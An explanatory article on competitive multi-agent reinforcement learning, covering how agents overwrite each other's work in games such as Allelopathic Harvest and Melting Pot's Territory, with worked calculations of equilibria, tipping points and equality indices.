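# Competitive reinforcement-learning agents that undo each other's work on shared resources, and whether they reach a fair split

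## What does it mean for learning agents to undo each other's work?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. When agents compete for the same space, they often undo each other's work. One claims a patch of ground, another takes it, and the first returns to take it back. Overwriting means changing a patch, or cell, that another agent has claimed, painted or planted, which undoes that agent's work.

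In a simple example, two agents, Red and Blue, share a strip of ten blank cells. At each step, an agent can move or paint a neighbouring cell in its own colour. A painted cell earns its owner one point per step once the paint has had a step to dry. Both agents head for the same cell near the middle. Red paints it, Blue paints over it, and Red paints over it again. The cell never dries, so neither agent earns anything from it, and the strip returns to the same state every two steps. The other nine cells stay blank. If each agent had painted the five cells nearest its own end, both would be earning five points per step.

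Agents also undo each other's work outside grids. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) describes experiments in which language-model agents took turns editing the same program. The researchers counted an overwrite whenever an agent removed at least half of the lines its predecessor had just added. They expected fewer overwrites when agents could see the history of who had changed what, but they found more. Judging by the transcripts, agents often mistook the earlier edits, which served a separate requirement, for a failed attempt at their own task. The measure tracks only text, so rewording a predecessor's lines without changing their function could also count as an overwrite.

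### Reward, policy and a moving target

The points in the painting game are the reward, a number that an agent receives after it acts. The agent chooses its actions using a policy, which gives the probability of each available action in each situation. It learns by adjusting its policy to get more reward over time.

"Over time" needs a definition, because a point now and a point much later may not count the same. The usual one is a sum in which each later reward shrinks by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

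r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

A point a hundred steps away counts for about 0.37 of a point now when γ is 0.99, and for almost nothing when γ is 0.9. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) used 0.99 for twelve agents that gathered apples in a gridworld, an environment made of square cells, like the strip but usually much larger. Each agent saw 20 cells ahead and 10 to either side, and chose among eight actions, such as stepping forward, turning and standing still.

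A world of this kind with several agents in it is a Markov game, a model that Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 under the name of stochastic game. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, list its five parts:

- the number of agents, N
- the set of possible states, which for the strip means every combination of colours, wet patches and positions
- a set of actions for each agent
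- a transition function T(s′ | s, a₁, …, a_N), the probability that state s′ follows state s when the agents take actions a₁ to a_N
- a reward function for each agent, Rᵢ(s, a₁, …, a_N, s′)

Both functions take the actions of all the agents as input, so what Red earns by painting a cell depends on what Blue does, which Red cannot control.

The simplest way to train agents in a Markov game is independent learning, in which each agent trains its own policy on its own rewards and treats the others as part of the environment. But the others are learning too, so each agent's environment keeps changing. Maisonhaute and colleagues give the example of rock-paper-scissors, where paper is the best reply to an opponent that always plays rock, but only until the opponent adapts. On the strip, Red might learn that the cells on the right are easy to take. If Blue then learns to guard them, what Red learned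 is no longer true, even though the strip looks the same to Red as before. Researchers call this the moving-target problem, or non-stationarity.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a survey of the theory, notes that the convergence proofs for a single learner assume an environment whose rules stay fixed. Without that assumption, independent learners may never settle, except in some special settings, though the survey adds that they often do acceptably in practice. In 2026, Maisonhaute and colleagues similarly write that independent learning does not address this moving-target problem, but cite good results with it in StarCraft, a combat video game. Those results come from agents on the same team, so they are weak evidence about agents that compete for cells.

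### When stopping helps both

Whether Red and Blue have any reason to stop undoing each other's work depends on the game's rewards. In *Territory Paint Wars* (2026), two agents move around a board of 100 tiles, each of which is neutral or belongs to one of them, and whoever has more tiles after 250 steps wins. This is a zero-sum game, meaning the agents' rewards always add up to the same total (strictly zero, but any constant is equivalent), so one agent can gain only if the other loses. A truce therefore can't benefit both agents, and taking the opponent's tiles is good play.

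The strip is different because a fight over one cell earns the two agents nothing, while a truce earns them a combined ten points per step. This makes it a mixed-motive game, in which the agents' interests partly agree and partly clash. *VS-Bench* (2025), a set of tests for vision-language models, formally defines such games as those where the agents' reward functions are neither identical nor zero-sum.

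A small rule can determine whether a game is zero-sum. Suppose that paint on the strip dried at once and that the agents had already painted all ten cells. From then on, the agents would earn ten points a step between them whoever held the cells, and repainting would only shift points from one agent to the other, so the game would be zero-sum. Both agents can gain from peace only if they lose something by fighting, such as points while the paint is wet or time they could have spent on something useful.

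Fighting can sometimes help the group, though. In an experiment by Perolat and colleagues, agents gathering apples could zap one another with a beam that removed the target from the game for 25 steps. Apples regrew only where other apples remained nearby. As the agents got better at picking, they stripped the orchard bare, and their harvest fell to less than half of what they had collected when they moved at random. Once they learned to zap each other, the harvest recovered to slightly above its initial level, because some agents were always out of play and the apples had time to grow back.

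The 2017 result involved a resource that can be overharvested, and a newer result points the other way. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), a language model wrote policies as program code for a similar gathering game. Its best policy assigned each cell to the agent with the shortest path to it, and no agent ever fired the beam. A rival policy, which gave each agent a fixed band of columns and added elaborate routines for chasing and zapping, earned less. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of combat, since the better policy also redrew its territories as the agents moved, and neither policy was trained by trial and error. Still, the result fits the strip example, in which agents earn nothing on the steps they spend fighting.

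An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody can improve it for one agent without making another worse off. The standoff over the middle cell is far from Pareto-optimal, because both agents could have more. Any arrangement that keeps all ten cells dry is Pareto-optimal, even the one in which Red owns everything, since Blue could gain a cell only if Red lost one. As Maisonhaute and colleagues note, every outcome of a zero-sum game is Pareto-optimal, so the term cannot be used to distinguish between outcomes there. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines conflict as any outcome of a mixed-motive game that is not Pareto-optimal. By that definition, the standoff is conflict, but Red owning all ten cells is not.

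The other term is equilibrium, or Nash equilibrium: a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. Because a policy covers every situation, it also covers what an agent does when the other misbehaves, and peace can depend on that part. Say that Red and Blue both follow this policy: keep to your own half, but if the other crosses the middle, repaint its cells from then on. Suppose that crossing would bring Red six points on the first step, and that the fight afterwards would leave it with two points a step at best. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying at home is worth 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50 points. Crossing is worth 6 + 0.9 × 2/(1 − 0.9) = 24 points. Red does better at home, the same sums hold for Blue, and the peaceful split is an equilibrium. With a discount factor of 0.2 the two figures are 6.25 and 6.5, so crossing pays and the peace no longer holds. (The switch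 comes at 0.25.)

The same strip can also have a bad equilibrium. If Blue repaints no matter what Red does, Red earns its two points a step by repainting in return and loses its cells one after another if it stops. Neither agent gains by stopping alone, although both would gain if they stopped together. The standoff on the blank strip isn't an equilibrium, because either agent would do better by leaving to paint something else, whatever the other did. Agents that stay stuck there have failed to learn this.

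### Peaceful and equal are separate questions

Red and Blue may keep overwriting each other, stop at an unequal split, such as eight cells for Red and two for Blue, or stop at an equal one. Counting how often they repaint each other's cells can show whether they have stopped, but the count alone can't show whether the split is equal.

For that, experimenters commonly use an equality index, which is one minus the Gini coefficient, the measure of inequality that economists apply to incomes. Perolat and colleagues write it as follows, where Rᵢ is the total reward of agent i and the double sum runs over every ordered pair of agents:

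E = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|) / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ)

For a split of 8 and 2, the difference is 6. It enters the sum twice, once for each order of the pair, which gives 12. The denominator is 2 × 2 × 10 = 40, so E = 1 − 12/40 = 0.7.

| Outcome on the strip | Points per step (Red, Blue) | Equality index | Pareto-optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standoff over one cell | 0, 0 | no value (division by zero) | no |
| Equal split | 5, 5 | 1 | yes |
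| Unequal split | 8, 2 | 0.7 | yes |
| One agent owns everything | 10, 0 | 0.5 | yes |

The equality index of 0.5 in the last row represents the greatest possible inequality, because it is the lowest value the formula can give with two agents. With N agents the minimum is 1/N, or about 0.08 for twelve, so values are not comparable between games with different numbers of players. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, use a version that treats negative totals as zero. They describe it as reaching 0 when a single player takes everything, but its minimum is also 1/N.

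The index also depends only on proportions, so two agents that fight the whole time and finish with one point each still get a perfect score of 1. This is one reason Perolat and colleagues argued that no single number can describe a mixed-motive game. They reported the total harvest, its sustainability, equality and peace together, measuring peace by how many agents were still in play.

Their experiments also showed that inequality can arise when one agent learns sooner than the others. On maps whose walls enclosed regions with a single entrance, the first agent to learn to keep the others out took most of the reward for a long time. Its lead eventually faded if the regions were equally rich, but lasted if one region was richer than the rest. Learning first brought no such advantage on maps with several entrances or no walls. All these agents had the same abilities, so a symmetric game does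 not guarantee an equal result. In Territory, a game in the Melting Pot collection, players can likewise either divide the ground peacefully or destroy it while competing for it.

An equal split looks obviously fair when each cell is worth the same to both agents, as it has been so far, but less so when the agents want different things. Suppose the five cells on the left are worth four points each to Red and the other five are worth nothing to it, while every cell is still worth one point to Blue. If each agent holds five cells, with Red on the left, Red gets 20 points and Blue gets 5. To equalise the points, Red would have to keep only two of its good cells and let Blue have the other eight cells, which gives each agent 8 points but cuts the total from 25 to 16. Either arrangement could be called fair, depending partly on whether a point to Red means the same as a point to Blue. If the four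 is just a number a programmer picked, comparing their points may not mean much.

Researchers' fairness measures can also rank the same outcomes differently. Maisonhaute and colleagues describe a score that multiplies the agents' payoffs, so it ranks payoffs of 10 and 1 (product 10) above 3 and 3 (product 9). The equality index reverses that ranking, scoring them 0.59 and 1. The difference matters in practice because some standard test games give players conflicting preferences. In Allelopathic Harvest, for instance, players prefer berries of different colours, but the berries grow faster when more of them are the same colour.

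## What happens when agents can replant each other's crops?

Allelopathic Harvest is named after allelopathy, the way some plants suppress others growing nearby. Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, used the game to study conventions. A convention is one of several workable arrangements, which each agent keeps to because the others do, like driving on the left. The agents could not talk to each other or plan ahead. They learned only from which actions had earned rewards before, much as people form habits.

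Twenty-four agents walk around a grid with 685 berry plants in five colours, 137 of each. An agent can eat a ripe berry by stepping on the plant, which then turns unripe again. It can also change the colour of an unripe plant by firing a planting beam at it. A berry of the agent's favourite colour earns it 2 points, and any other berry earns 1. In the default version, each of four colours is the favourite of six agents, and the fifth is nobody's favourite.

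Plants ripen faster the more of them share a colour. All the agents therefore gain from a monoculture, in which every plant has the same colour, but the groups prefer different colours. (With two groups and two colours, this becomes the Bach or Stravinsky game, in which two people want to attend a concert together but prefer different ones.) If one agent turns a green plant red and another turns it back, both have spent time without bringing the field any closer to a monoculture.

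Each agent learns independently with its own neural network and sees only a window of 11 by 11 cells. An agent's body takes on the colour it last planted, so the others can see which colour it is working for. An agent can also zap others, removing them for 200 steps. The episode ends after 8,000 steps, and the field goes back to an even mix.

### What one colour is worth

The ripening formula in the 2020 paper gives probabilities above 1 for ordinary plant counts, so it can't be right as printed. A later version of the game has a simpler rule. As Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Melting Pot 2.0*, 16 agents share 348 plants in three colours for 2,000 steps. Eight agents prefer red, eight prefer green, and nobody prefers blue. At each step, an unripe plant ripens with probability

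p = 5 × 10⁻⁶ × b

where b is the number of plants of its colour on the whole map. If all the plants are unripe, a colour with b plants produces b × p, or 5 × 10⁻⁶ × b², ripe berries per step. Doubling the number of plants of a colour therefore quadruples its crop.

The field produces 3 × 5 × 10⁻⁶ × 116² ≈ 0.20 ripe berries per step with 116 plants of each colour, and about 0.61, three times as many, with 348 plants of a single colour. The table shows the results for each agent over a full episode, assuming that the agents eat every berry as soon as it ripens and that each gets an equal share of every colour.

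| Field | Ripe berries per step | Points for an agent that prefers red | Points for an agent that prefers green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three colours, evenly mixed | 0.20 | 34 | 34 |
| Half red, half green | 0.30 | 57 | 57 |
| All red | 0.61 | 151 | 76 |
| All blue | 0.61 | 76 | 76 |

These totals are upper limits, because a ripe plant that nobody has reached produces nothing more. The ratios are more reliable. An agent that prefers green gets three times as many berries from an all-red field as from an even mix, but each berry is worth 1 point instead of an average of 4/3. Its reward therefore rises by a factor of 3 ÷ 4/3 = 2.25, which is still half of what the winners earn. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) lists 384 plants and a ripening chance half as large, which changes the totals but not these ratios.

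The obvious compromise, splitting the field between red and green (second row), leaves every agent worse off than the losers in an all-red field, because dividing the field destroys half the crop. Even if each agent ate only its favourite colour, so that every berry was worth 2 points, it would earn 76, the same as the losers under all red. Red and Blue, by contrast, could divide their strip of cells down the middle without losing anything.

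### Why agents start by pulling in different directions

If everyone gains so much from a monoculture, it may seem odd that agents fight over single plants. But the gain from the first few plants is almost nothing. With r red, g green and b blue plants, an agent that prefers red earns, per step,

(5 × 10⁻⁶ / 16) × (2r² + g² + b²)

Suppose an agent that prefers red turns one green plant red in an evenly mixed field. The bracket grows by 2 × (117² − 116²) − (116² − 115²) = 235, or about 0.15 points over an episode. An agent that prefers green loses about 0.14 points from the same change. The gain and loss nearly cancel, so the game is close to zero-sum at the start of an episode, and the agent that prefers green has good reason to turn the plant back.

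This is the start-up problem, in which nobody contributes to a joint arrangement because too few others do yet. It eases as one colour pulls ahead. Suppose an agent that prefers green finds a blue plant. Replanting it as green adds 2 × (2g + 1) to the agent's bracket, and replanting it as red adds 2r + 1. Red becomes the better choice, even for this agent, once red plants outnumber green ones by slightly more than two to one. If green and blue have equal shares, that happens when red covers about half the field. The ripening curve in the 2020 game was steeper, so the tipping point there should come sooner.

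### Four starting points

Köster and colleagues separated the problems by varying whether the field started as a monoculture and whether the agents shared a favourite colour.

| Field at the start | Favourite colours | What the setting isolates | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One colour | The same for all | The most the field can yield | Highest |
| One colour | Four equal groups | Whether disagreement breaks up a finished monoculture | Highest |
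| Five colours, evenly mixed | The same for all | The free-rider problem | Lower |
| Five colours, evenly mixed | Four equal groups | Free-riding and the start-up problem together | Lowest |

In the second setting, most of the agents would have preferred a different colour, yet they soon learned not to plant or zap. Köster and colleagues also put agents that all preferred red into a yellow monoculture. These agents made no strong effort to turn the field red, even though each would have earned twice as much from red berries. So agents that start in an arrangement can keep to it even when none of them would have chosen it.

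In the third setting, all the agents preferred the same colour, but they stopped planting it when it made up only about 58% of the field. This is the free-rider problem, in which agents benefit from a shared arrangement but leave the work of maintaining it to others.

Under the later rule, the agent that does the planting gets little of the benefit. If a field is 58% red and the rest is split evenly between green and blue, turning one more blue plant red at the start of an episode brings the sixteen agents about 4.6 points in total. The planter gets about 0.4 of those points if it prefers red.

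Discounting shrinks the planter's 0.4 points further, to about 0.02. All these experiments used a discount factor of 0.99, which gives the whole future about as much weight as the next 100 steps. The same agent earns about 0.03 points per step from harvesting on average, so even in the one step it takes to fire the beam, it gives up more than it gains by planting. By this estimate, agents under the later rule should hardly plant at all unless they get to eat more than their share of what they plant. Köster and colleagues chose a ripening curve to encourage agents to converge on one colour, which may be why theirs reached 0.58.

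### Critical mass

No colour got far ahead when the four groups were equal and the field was mixed. Köster and colleagues then varied the size of the largest group, which preferred yellow, and spread the remaining agents evenly over red, green and blue. In each run, either no colour pulled ahead and the harvest stayed low, or yellow spread and the harvest was high. Agents contributed almost nothing to the leading colour until the largest group reached a certain size, above which their contributions rose quickly to the level that produces the 0.58 share.

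Researchers who study collective action call such a threshold a critical mass. A large group was necessary for a good harvest, but some runs with a large yellow group still failed. Only seven runs reached the high harvest, so the evidence for a sharp threshold is suggestive at best.

A longer experiment had groups of 11, 5, 4 and 4 agents, and the group of 11 preferred red. If every agent had planted only its favourite colour, red would have covered 11/24 of the field, or 46%. Köster and colleagues measure conventions by how far the actual colours depart from this kind of prediction, with a larger departure indicating more coordination. Each group began by planting its own colour. Then the blue group began planting red, and later the yellow group did too, at which point yellow collapsed as a secondary colour. Both groups planted red instead of their favourite colour because it earned them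 more reward.

The tipping-point calculation fits this outcome fairly well. If planting is proportional to group size, red outnumbers the other preferred colours by 11 to 5 or 11 to 4, both above the two-to-one threshold, while equal groups never reach it. The close match is partly luck, though, because the two versions of the game have different ripening curves.

In another experiment, 16 agents with the usual 2-to-1 preference faced 8 agents whose preference the researchers strengthened from run to run. The smaller group could shift the field towards its own colour only when its preference was very strong. This also agrees with the arithmetic. Under the later rule, an agent that values its favourite berries t times as much as others should hold out until the leading colour outnumbers its favourite by about t to one.

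Köster and colleagues found that groups of eight agents generally did better when every agent got 3 points for its favourite berry than when the reward ranged from 2 to 5 with the same average. They had expected the mixed groups to benefit from a few enthusiasts, who would plant early and draw the others in. The mixed groups may have done worse because the agents with the mildest preferences gave up first, which left the group without a critical mass, but the experiment did not test this.

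The winning colour may have more agents behind it, stronger preferences, or even just a brighter shade on the screen, and none of these advantages has much to do with fairness. One remedy would be to take turns, with red in one episode and green in the next, which would give every agent about 114 points per episode on average under the later rule, but agents trained this way seem unable to do that. When Köster and colleagues drew the 24 players for each episode from a pool of 12 networks, so that the majority colour varied by chance, the agents did not adapt to each episode's majority. They changed conventions only slowly, over the course of training.

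### Why a monoculture holds

Köster and colleagues argue that a monoculture is a Nash equilibrium, so no agent gains by breaking it up alone. Let F(x) be the chance that a plant ripens when its colour covers a share x of the field, let δ be the largest share that a single agent can convert to its own colour, and let t be how many times more it values its own colour than the dominant one. Their condition is

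t < (F(1) − F(1 − δ)) / F(δ)

The numerator is what the dominant colour loses when it shrinks from the whole field to 1 − δ of it, and the denominator is what the new colour gains. If F curves upwards, the loss is larger than the gain, so an agent would need an unusually strong preference to make up the difference.

The later rule is a straight line, and with a straight line the fraction is exactly 1. The condition then fails for any agent with a favourite, including the usual t = 2. But F is the chance for a single plant, while agents earn points from the total crop, which also depends on how many plants there are. Putting the total crop in place of F gives

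t < (1 − (1 − δ)²) / δ² = 2/δ − 1

An agent that could convert 5% of the field to its own colour would need to value that colour 39 times as much as the dominant one before converting it increased its reward. An agent that valued its own colour twice as much (t = 2) would have to convert more than two-thirds of the field by itself. The monoculture is safe under the later rule too, although the printed condition doesn't show it.

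The calculation assumes that everyone shares every crop. If one of the 16 agents could keep a patch to itself and still eat its sixteenth of everything else, it would break even by converting 22 plants, not counting the time it spent planting and guarding. A private patch of 50 plants would earn it about 30 extra points per episode, on top of the 76 that a loser normally earns. The monoculture is therefore stable partly because agents can't fence anything off. Köster and colleagues also tested a map divided by walls into four quarters, and the agents there zapped each other more.

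They also argue that every monoculture is Pareto-optimal as long as at least two groups prefer different colours, because switching to another colour would hurt the group that loses its favourite. This is true of red and green, but not of blue, which nobody prefers. Going from all blue to all red would double the reward of eight agents and leave the other eight no worse off, apart from the work of replanting. The exception matters because the field settled on blue in some runs by Vinitsky and colleagues with agents that also learned what their group punishes.

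The equality index makes the blue field look better than it is. All blue and an even mix both get a perfect score of 1, while all red gets about 0.83. *Allelopathic Harvest Open*, the documentation for a port of the game to another software library, lists "planting wars" among the bad equilibria, along with monocultures that benefit one group while "starving the others". "Starving" is an overstatement under the standard rewards, because an agent on the losing side earns more than twice what it would get from an even mix. The split may still be unfair, since that agent earns half as much as its neighbours for the same work.

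### Less fighting or less work?

In the run with groups of 11, 5, 4 and 4, total planting kept falling throughout training. Köster and colleagues take this to suggest that "players learn to overwrite each others' actions less". But planting would also fall if the agents were learning to free-ride, eating more and leaving the planting to others.

The planting total doesn't show which of these explanations is right. In the four settings described above, agents that shared a favourite colour planted more than the four rival groups, even though they had less reason to compete. Vinitsky and colleagues found another reason to plant. In their version, an agent that eats a berry may turn grey, which marks it as a likely free-rider. At first the agents learned to recolour berries rapidly just to avoid looking like free-riders. The researchers then changed the rule so that agents turned grey less often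 as one colour took over.

The colours of the field better show whether agents are overwriting each other less or only free-riding more. Each episode of the 2020 game starts with 137 red plants, and reaching a 0.58 share, or about 397 plants, takes at least 260 successful recolourings. Any planting beyond that minimum went into other colours or into undoing and redoing work. If agents are overwriting each other less, planting should fall towards the minimum while the leading colour keeps its share. If they are only free-riding more, its share should fall too, because the field has to be replanted every episode.

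In the long run, red's share grew while planting fell. A larger part of the remaining planting must therefore have favored red, which supports Köster and colleagues' interpretation. They also report similar results from runs with different random starting points.

Free-riding could still explain part of the decline in overwriting. Overwriting would fall if the agents that prefer green stopped planting and only ate the red crop. The blue and yellow groups did switch to planting red, so they hadn't given up planting altogether, but one or two members could have done all of a group's planting while the rest only ate.

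A record of every shot of the planting beam would settle this question if it listed which agent fired, which agent had last planted that cell, and the cell's colour before and after. Overwriting could then be measured as the share of shots that undo another agent's planting from the same episode, and free-riding as the number of agents that eat regularly but rarely plant. The two measures could fall together or move in opposite directions. Without such a record, the safest conclusion is that the agents wasted less of their planting, perhaps partly because some of them planted less.

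### Later runs

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2020 experiment with newer agents, and recent work mostly uses other games. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) tests its method on three games from the Melting Pot collection and describes two of them, Commons Harvest and Clean Up, as standard benchmarks. In Commons Harvest the agents must avoid picking too many apples, and in Clean Up they must keep a river clean so that apples grow. Neither game lets an agent replant what another has planted.

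A high total score in Melting Pot is also weak evidence that agents have learned to stop undoing each other's work. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the results of a Melting Pot contest in which 23 teams submitted agents. The top entries were more likely to score well in scenarios that demanded no cooperation, and the winner relied on hand-written rules tailored to particular games.

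*Normative Modules* (2024) is closer in theme. The researchers placed a single language-model agent in a farming village with five kinds of fruit, where all the other villagers follow hard-coded rules. They told the agent that the community does better if everyone harvests the same fruit, and one or more chieftains announce which fruit to pick. Agents in Allelopathic Harvest have to discover for themselves both the benefit of choosing the same colour and which colour to choose.

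Agapiou and colleagues used Allelopathic Harvest to test whether agents can follow a convention they had no part in making. One scenario places four agents that prefer red among twelve that habitually plant green. The four are too few to change the field, so they have to go along with green. By the tipping-point calculation, this is also their better choice as long as green plants outnumber red ones by more than two to one.

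The closest thing to a replication is a baseline that Vinitsky and colleagues ran in 2021 with 16 ordinary independent learners. Across 20 runs, these agents were less likely to unite behind one colour than agents that also learned from public punishments. The agents that learned from punishments brought the leading colour above half the field on average. Vinitsky and colleagues note that an evenly mixed field can mean either that everyone is free-riding or that the agents are cancelling out each other's planting. They report that one run fell back into "full free-riding" late in training, but its agents may still have been replanting each other's berries, since the plotted colour shares can't rule this out.

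## What happens when a claimed cell pays only its owner?

In Allelopathic Harvest, any agent can eat the berries that another has planted, so an agent that has stopped fighting can look much like one that has stopped working. Free-riding is much harder in Territory, a set of three games in the same Melting Pot collection. Agents claim walls by painting them, and a painted wall rewards only the agent whose colour it has, so an agent has to take another's wall to benefit from it.

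An agent can paint a wall by touching it with a brush or by throwing paint up to two cells ahead. The paint dries after 25 steps if nobody repaints the wall before then. A wet wall earns nothing, but a dry wall rewards its owner at random, at a rate of 0.01 per step. *Territory*, the documentation for a port of the game to another software library, gives the reward as 1 point, so a dry wall earns its owner about one point every hundred steps.

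Agents can also fire a zapping beam. Two hits destroy a wall for good and leave open floor. Two hits on a player remove it for the rest of the episode, and all its walls become unclaimed.

An agent can apparently paint over a rival's dry wall. Agapiou and colleagues, who set out these rules in 2022, don't say so outright, but they describe bots that invade their neighbours' territory and claim the walls there. A repainted wall would change owner and have to dry again.

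### What a repaint costs

A repainted wall gives no reward for 25 steps, so each repaint of a dry wall removes 25 × 0.01 = 0.25 points on average. If two agents repaint the same wall every 50 steps, they lose half of its reward, and if every 100 steps, they lose a quarter.

The loss is different from each agent's perspective. Agapiou and colleagues trained their agents with a discount factor of 0.99, which makes a dry wall worth 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1 point to an owner that keeps it. A freshly painted wall is worth 0.99²⁵ ≈ 0.78 points because its rewards start 25 steps later. The table assumes a long episode and leaves out the time agents spend walking and aiming.

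| What an agent does to one wall | Gain to that agent | Change for the previous owner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paints an unclaimed wall | +0.78 | none | +0.78 |
| Repaints a rival's dry wall and keeps it | +0.78 | −1.00 | −0.22 |
| Repaints it, but the owner paints it back 10 steps later | 0 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Destroys it with two zaps | 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

The painter gains 0.78 points whether the wall was free or belonged to another agent. Taking an owned wall hurts only the previous owner, and an agent that learns only from its own rewards has no incentive to avoid that unless the owner retaliates. An agent also gives up little by attacking, because its dry walls keep earning it points while it is away. Once the agents have claimed every wall, they have little else to do.

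An owner that repaints quickly cancels the attacker's gain. The attacker can avoid this by removing the owner first, which frees all of the owner's walls at once and prevents retaliation. Each of those walls is then worth 0.78 points to whoever paints it.

### Three maps, three border problems

The rules are the same on every map, but the agents face different problems in dividing the walls.

| Map | Players | Where they start | What they have to settle |
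|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 9 | Close together, at a distance from the walls | Who gets the areas with more walls |
| Rooms | 9 | Each in a separate room | Whether to keep to the rooms |
| Inside Out | 5 | Around the edge of a maze that changes every episode | Where the borders run, which they must work out afresh each time |

Rooms has the most obvious peaceful solution, since each agent can paint its own room. But one invasion can set off others, because an agent that attacks a neighbour leaves its own walls unguarded and gives a third agent a reason to invade. The agents can only reach each other by breaking down walls, so fighting also permanently shrinks the resource they are dividing.

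Agapiou and colleagues also built bots to test trained agents against. Some of these bots were very aggressive, even though they got no reward for aggression. They learned it because they trained alongside other agents that earned a bonus for zapping. An agent's readiness to fight can therefore depend on the agents it trained with as well as on the game's payoffs.

### How the baseline agents did

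Agapiou and colleagues trained agents with three standard learning algorithms, for a billion steps each, and then mixed them with unfamiliar bots. They scaled the scores so that the worst agent got 0 and the best got 1. The best was usually an "exploiter", an agent trained directly on the test.

In Inside Out, an exploiter trained against four aggressive bots scored no better against them than an agent that moved at random. A high scaled score on this test is therefore weak evidence that an agent plays well.

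The random agent also beat some of the trained ones in two other tests. In one, a single agent shared the Inside Out map with four bots that claimed moderate territories and mostly tolerated their neighbours. In the other, it shared the Rooms map with eight bots that did nothing, so it could claim any wall unopposed. The trained agents may have learned to stay in their own rooms, which would be a good habit among active neighbours, or they may have been bad at the game.

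### Peace within the team

Trivedi, Khan and colleagues report in *Melting Pot Contest* (2024) that 8 of the 23 teams in the final of a public contest scored higher than the best of these 2022 baselines. The contest covered four games, including Rooms and Allelopathic Harvest, and tested each entry on 51 scenarios that the teams had not seen.

In Rooms, the winning team's hand-written agents each began with a fixed routine of turning and firing paint. They treated neighbours that did the same as teammates and all others as outsiders. The agents then claimed the nearest wall that was free or belonged to an outsider, and from step 70 they broke through walls to reach more. They also chased outsiders, exploiting the delay before an outsider could fire its beam again.

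Another of the top six teams gave its agents a similar signal. They started by painting only the middle of the wall on each side, which let them avoid damaging fights with each other before they went after everyone else's territory.

In one recorded game, two submitted agents removed the only outsider and then shared the territory. Agents like these have stopped undoing each other's work, but only within their team. Trivedi and colleagues found that high-scoring entries, especially those that relied on hand-written rules, often left the outsiders with low returns.

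The ranking encouraged this because it used only the average reward of a team's own agents. Suppose two submitted agents and one outsider compete for 30 walls, and all 30 end up dry.

| Outcome | Walls (submitted, submitted, outsider) | Points per step per submitted agent | Equality index for all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three share | 10, 10, 10 | 0.10 | 1 |
| The outsider is out, and the other two share | 15, 15, 0 | 0.15 | 0.67 |
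| The outsider is out, and one agent takes everything | 30, 0, 0 | 0.15 | 0.33 |

Removing the outsider raises the team's score by half, but the score is then the same whether the two teammates share equally or one takes everything. The total of all three players' rewards doesn't reveal the problem either, because it is 0.30 points per step in every row. Trivedi and colleagues concluded that the contest should have used several measures of social welfare.

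The 2025 reanalysis by Tešić and colleagues supports their concern. The researchers estimated the probability that each entry had each of seven abilities, including reciprocity and following a convention. Some low-scoring entries had much higher estimates for both of these than some high-scoring entries did. However, the analysis pooled all four games, so it can't show how much of the pattern comes from Territory. Some abilities also mattered in only a few scenarios, which makes their estimates rough.

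### When keeping others out helps

A dry wall in Territory gives the same reward whoever owns it, so removing a rival can only change who collects that reward. Apples, by contrast, stop growing back if agents pick too many. In Perolat and colleagues' 2017 orchard, an empty spot had a 10% chance per step of growing an apple if more than four apples remained nearby, a 1% chance if one or two did, and no chance if none did.

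An agent alone in an orchard learned to harvest it sustainably. Twelve agents sharing an orchard stripped it at first, and the harvest recovered only after they learned to zap each other, which kept some of them out of play. Perolat and colleagues then gave just one of the twelve the ability to zap. That agent learned to patrol a small territory and drive the others out. It kept its apples growing and collected more than the other agents, which stripped most of the remaining map.

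Keeping other agents out therefore made the harvest more sustainable inside the territory. It also made rewards less equal across the group, as it did on the walled maps where every agent could zap. When no agent could zap, the group often used up the apples before the episode ended.

Perolat and colleagues next estimated what the agents would earn if each could choose between a policy that zaps and one that never does. Late in training, an agent earned more by zapping no matter how many others did it, so in equilibrium all twelve would zap. The average harvest was highest when five agents zapped and seven did not. But the five earned more than the seven, so each of the seven had a reason to start zapping too.

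The peaceful policy in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) avoided this difficulty by assigning the cells to all the agents, so it didn't depend on independent learners leaving each other's areas alone.

### Poor play or poor training?

The baseline agents that did worse than random in Rooms could have been showing restraint or just playing badly. *Territory Paint Wars*, the 2026 study of a zero-sum painting game, shows that a trained agent can play badly for reasons unrelated to strategy.

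In that game, an agent can lock the tile it stands on, which stops the opponent from ever repainting it. The first agent trained for 84,000 episodes with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm. It then won only 26.8% of its games against an opponent that moved at random, although two random players each win about half. The study traces this to five faults in the implementation:

- The agent got no reward for winning.
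- It earned points at every step for all the locks it had ever placed, so five locks placed at step 50 brought in 50 points, while gaining a tile brought in 0.1.
- The method for crediting early moves discounted later rewards so heavily that a reward at the end of the game counted for only 8% of its value at the first step.
- The network received raw numbers on very different scales, such as positions from 0 to 9 and a step counter from 0 to 250.
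- The program decided who had won by comparing total rewards, which the lock bonus had distorted, instead of counting tiles.

The last fault affects scoring more than learning, so some of the reported losses may have been miscounted wins.

With all five faults fixed, a new agent won 73.5% of its games against the random opponent after 8,000 episodes, but only 21.6% after 12,000. It had been training against a second learning agent, and the two had adapted to each other so closely that the first could no longer play well against other opponents. The decline didn't show in their games against each other, where each kept winning about half the time.

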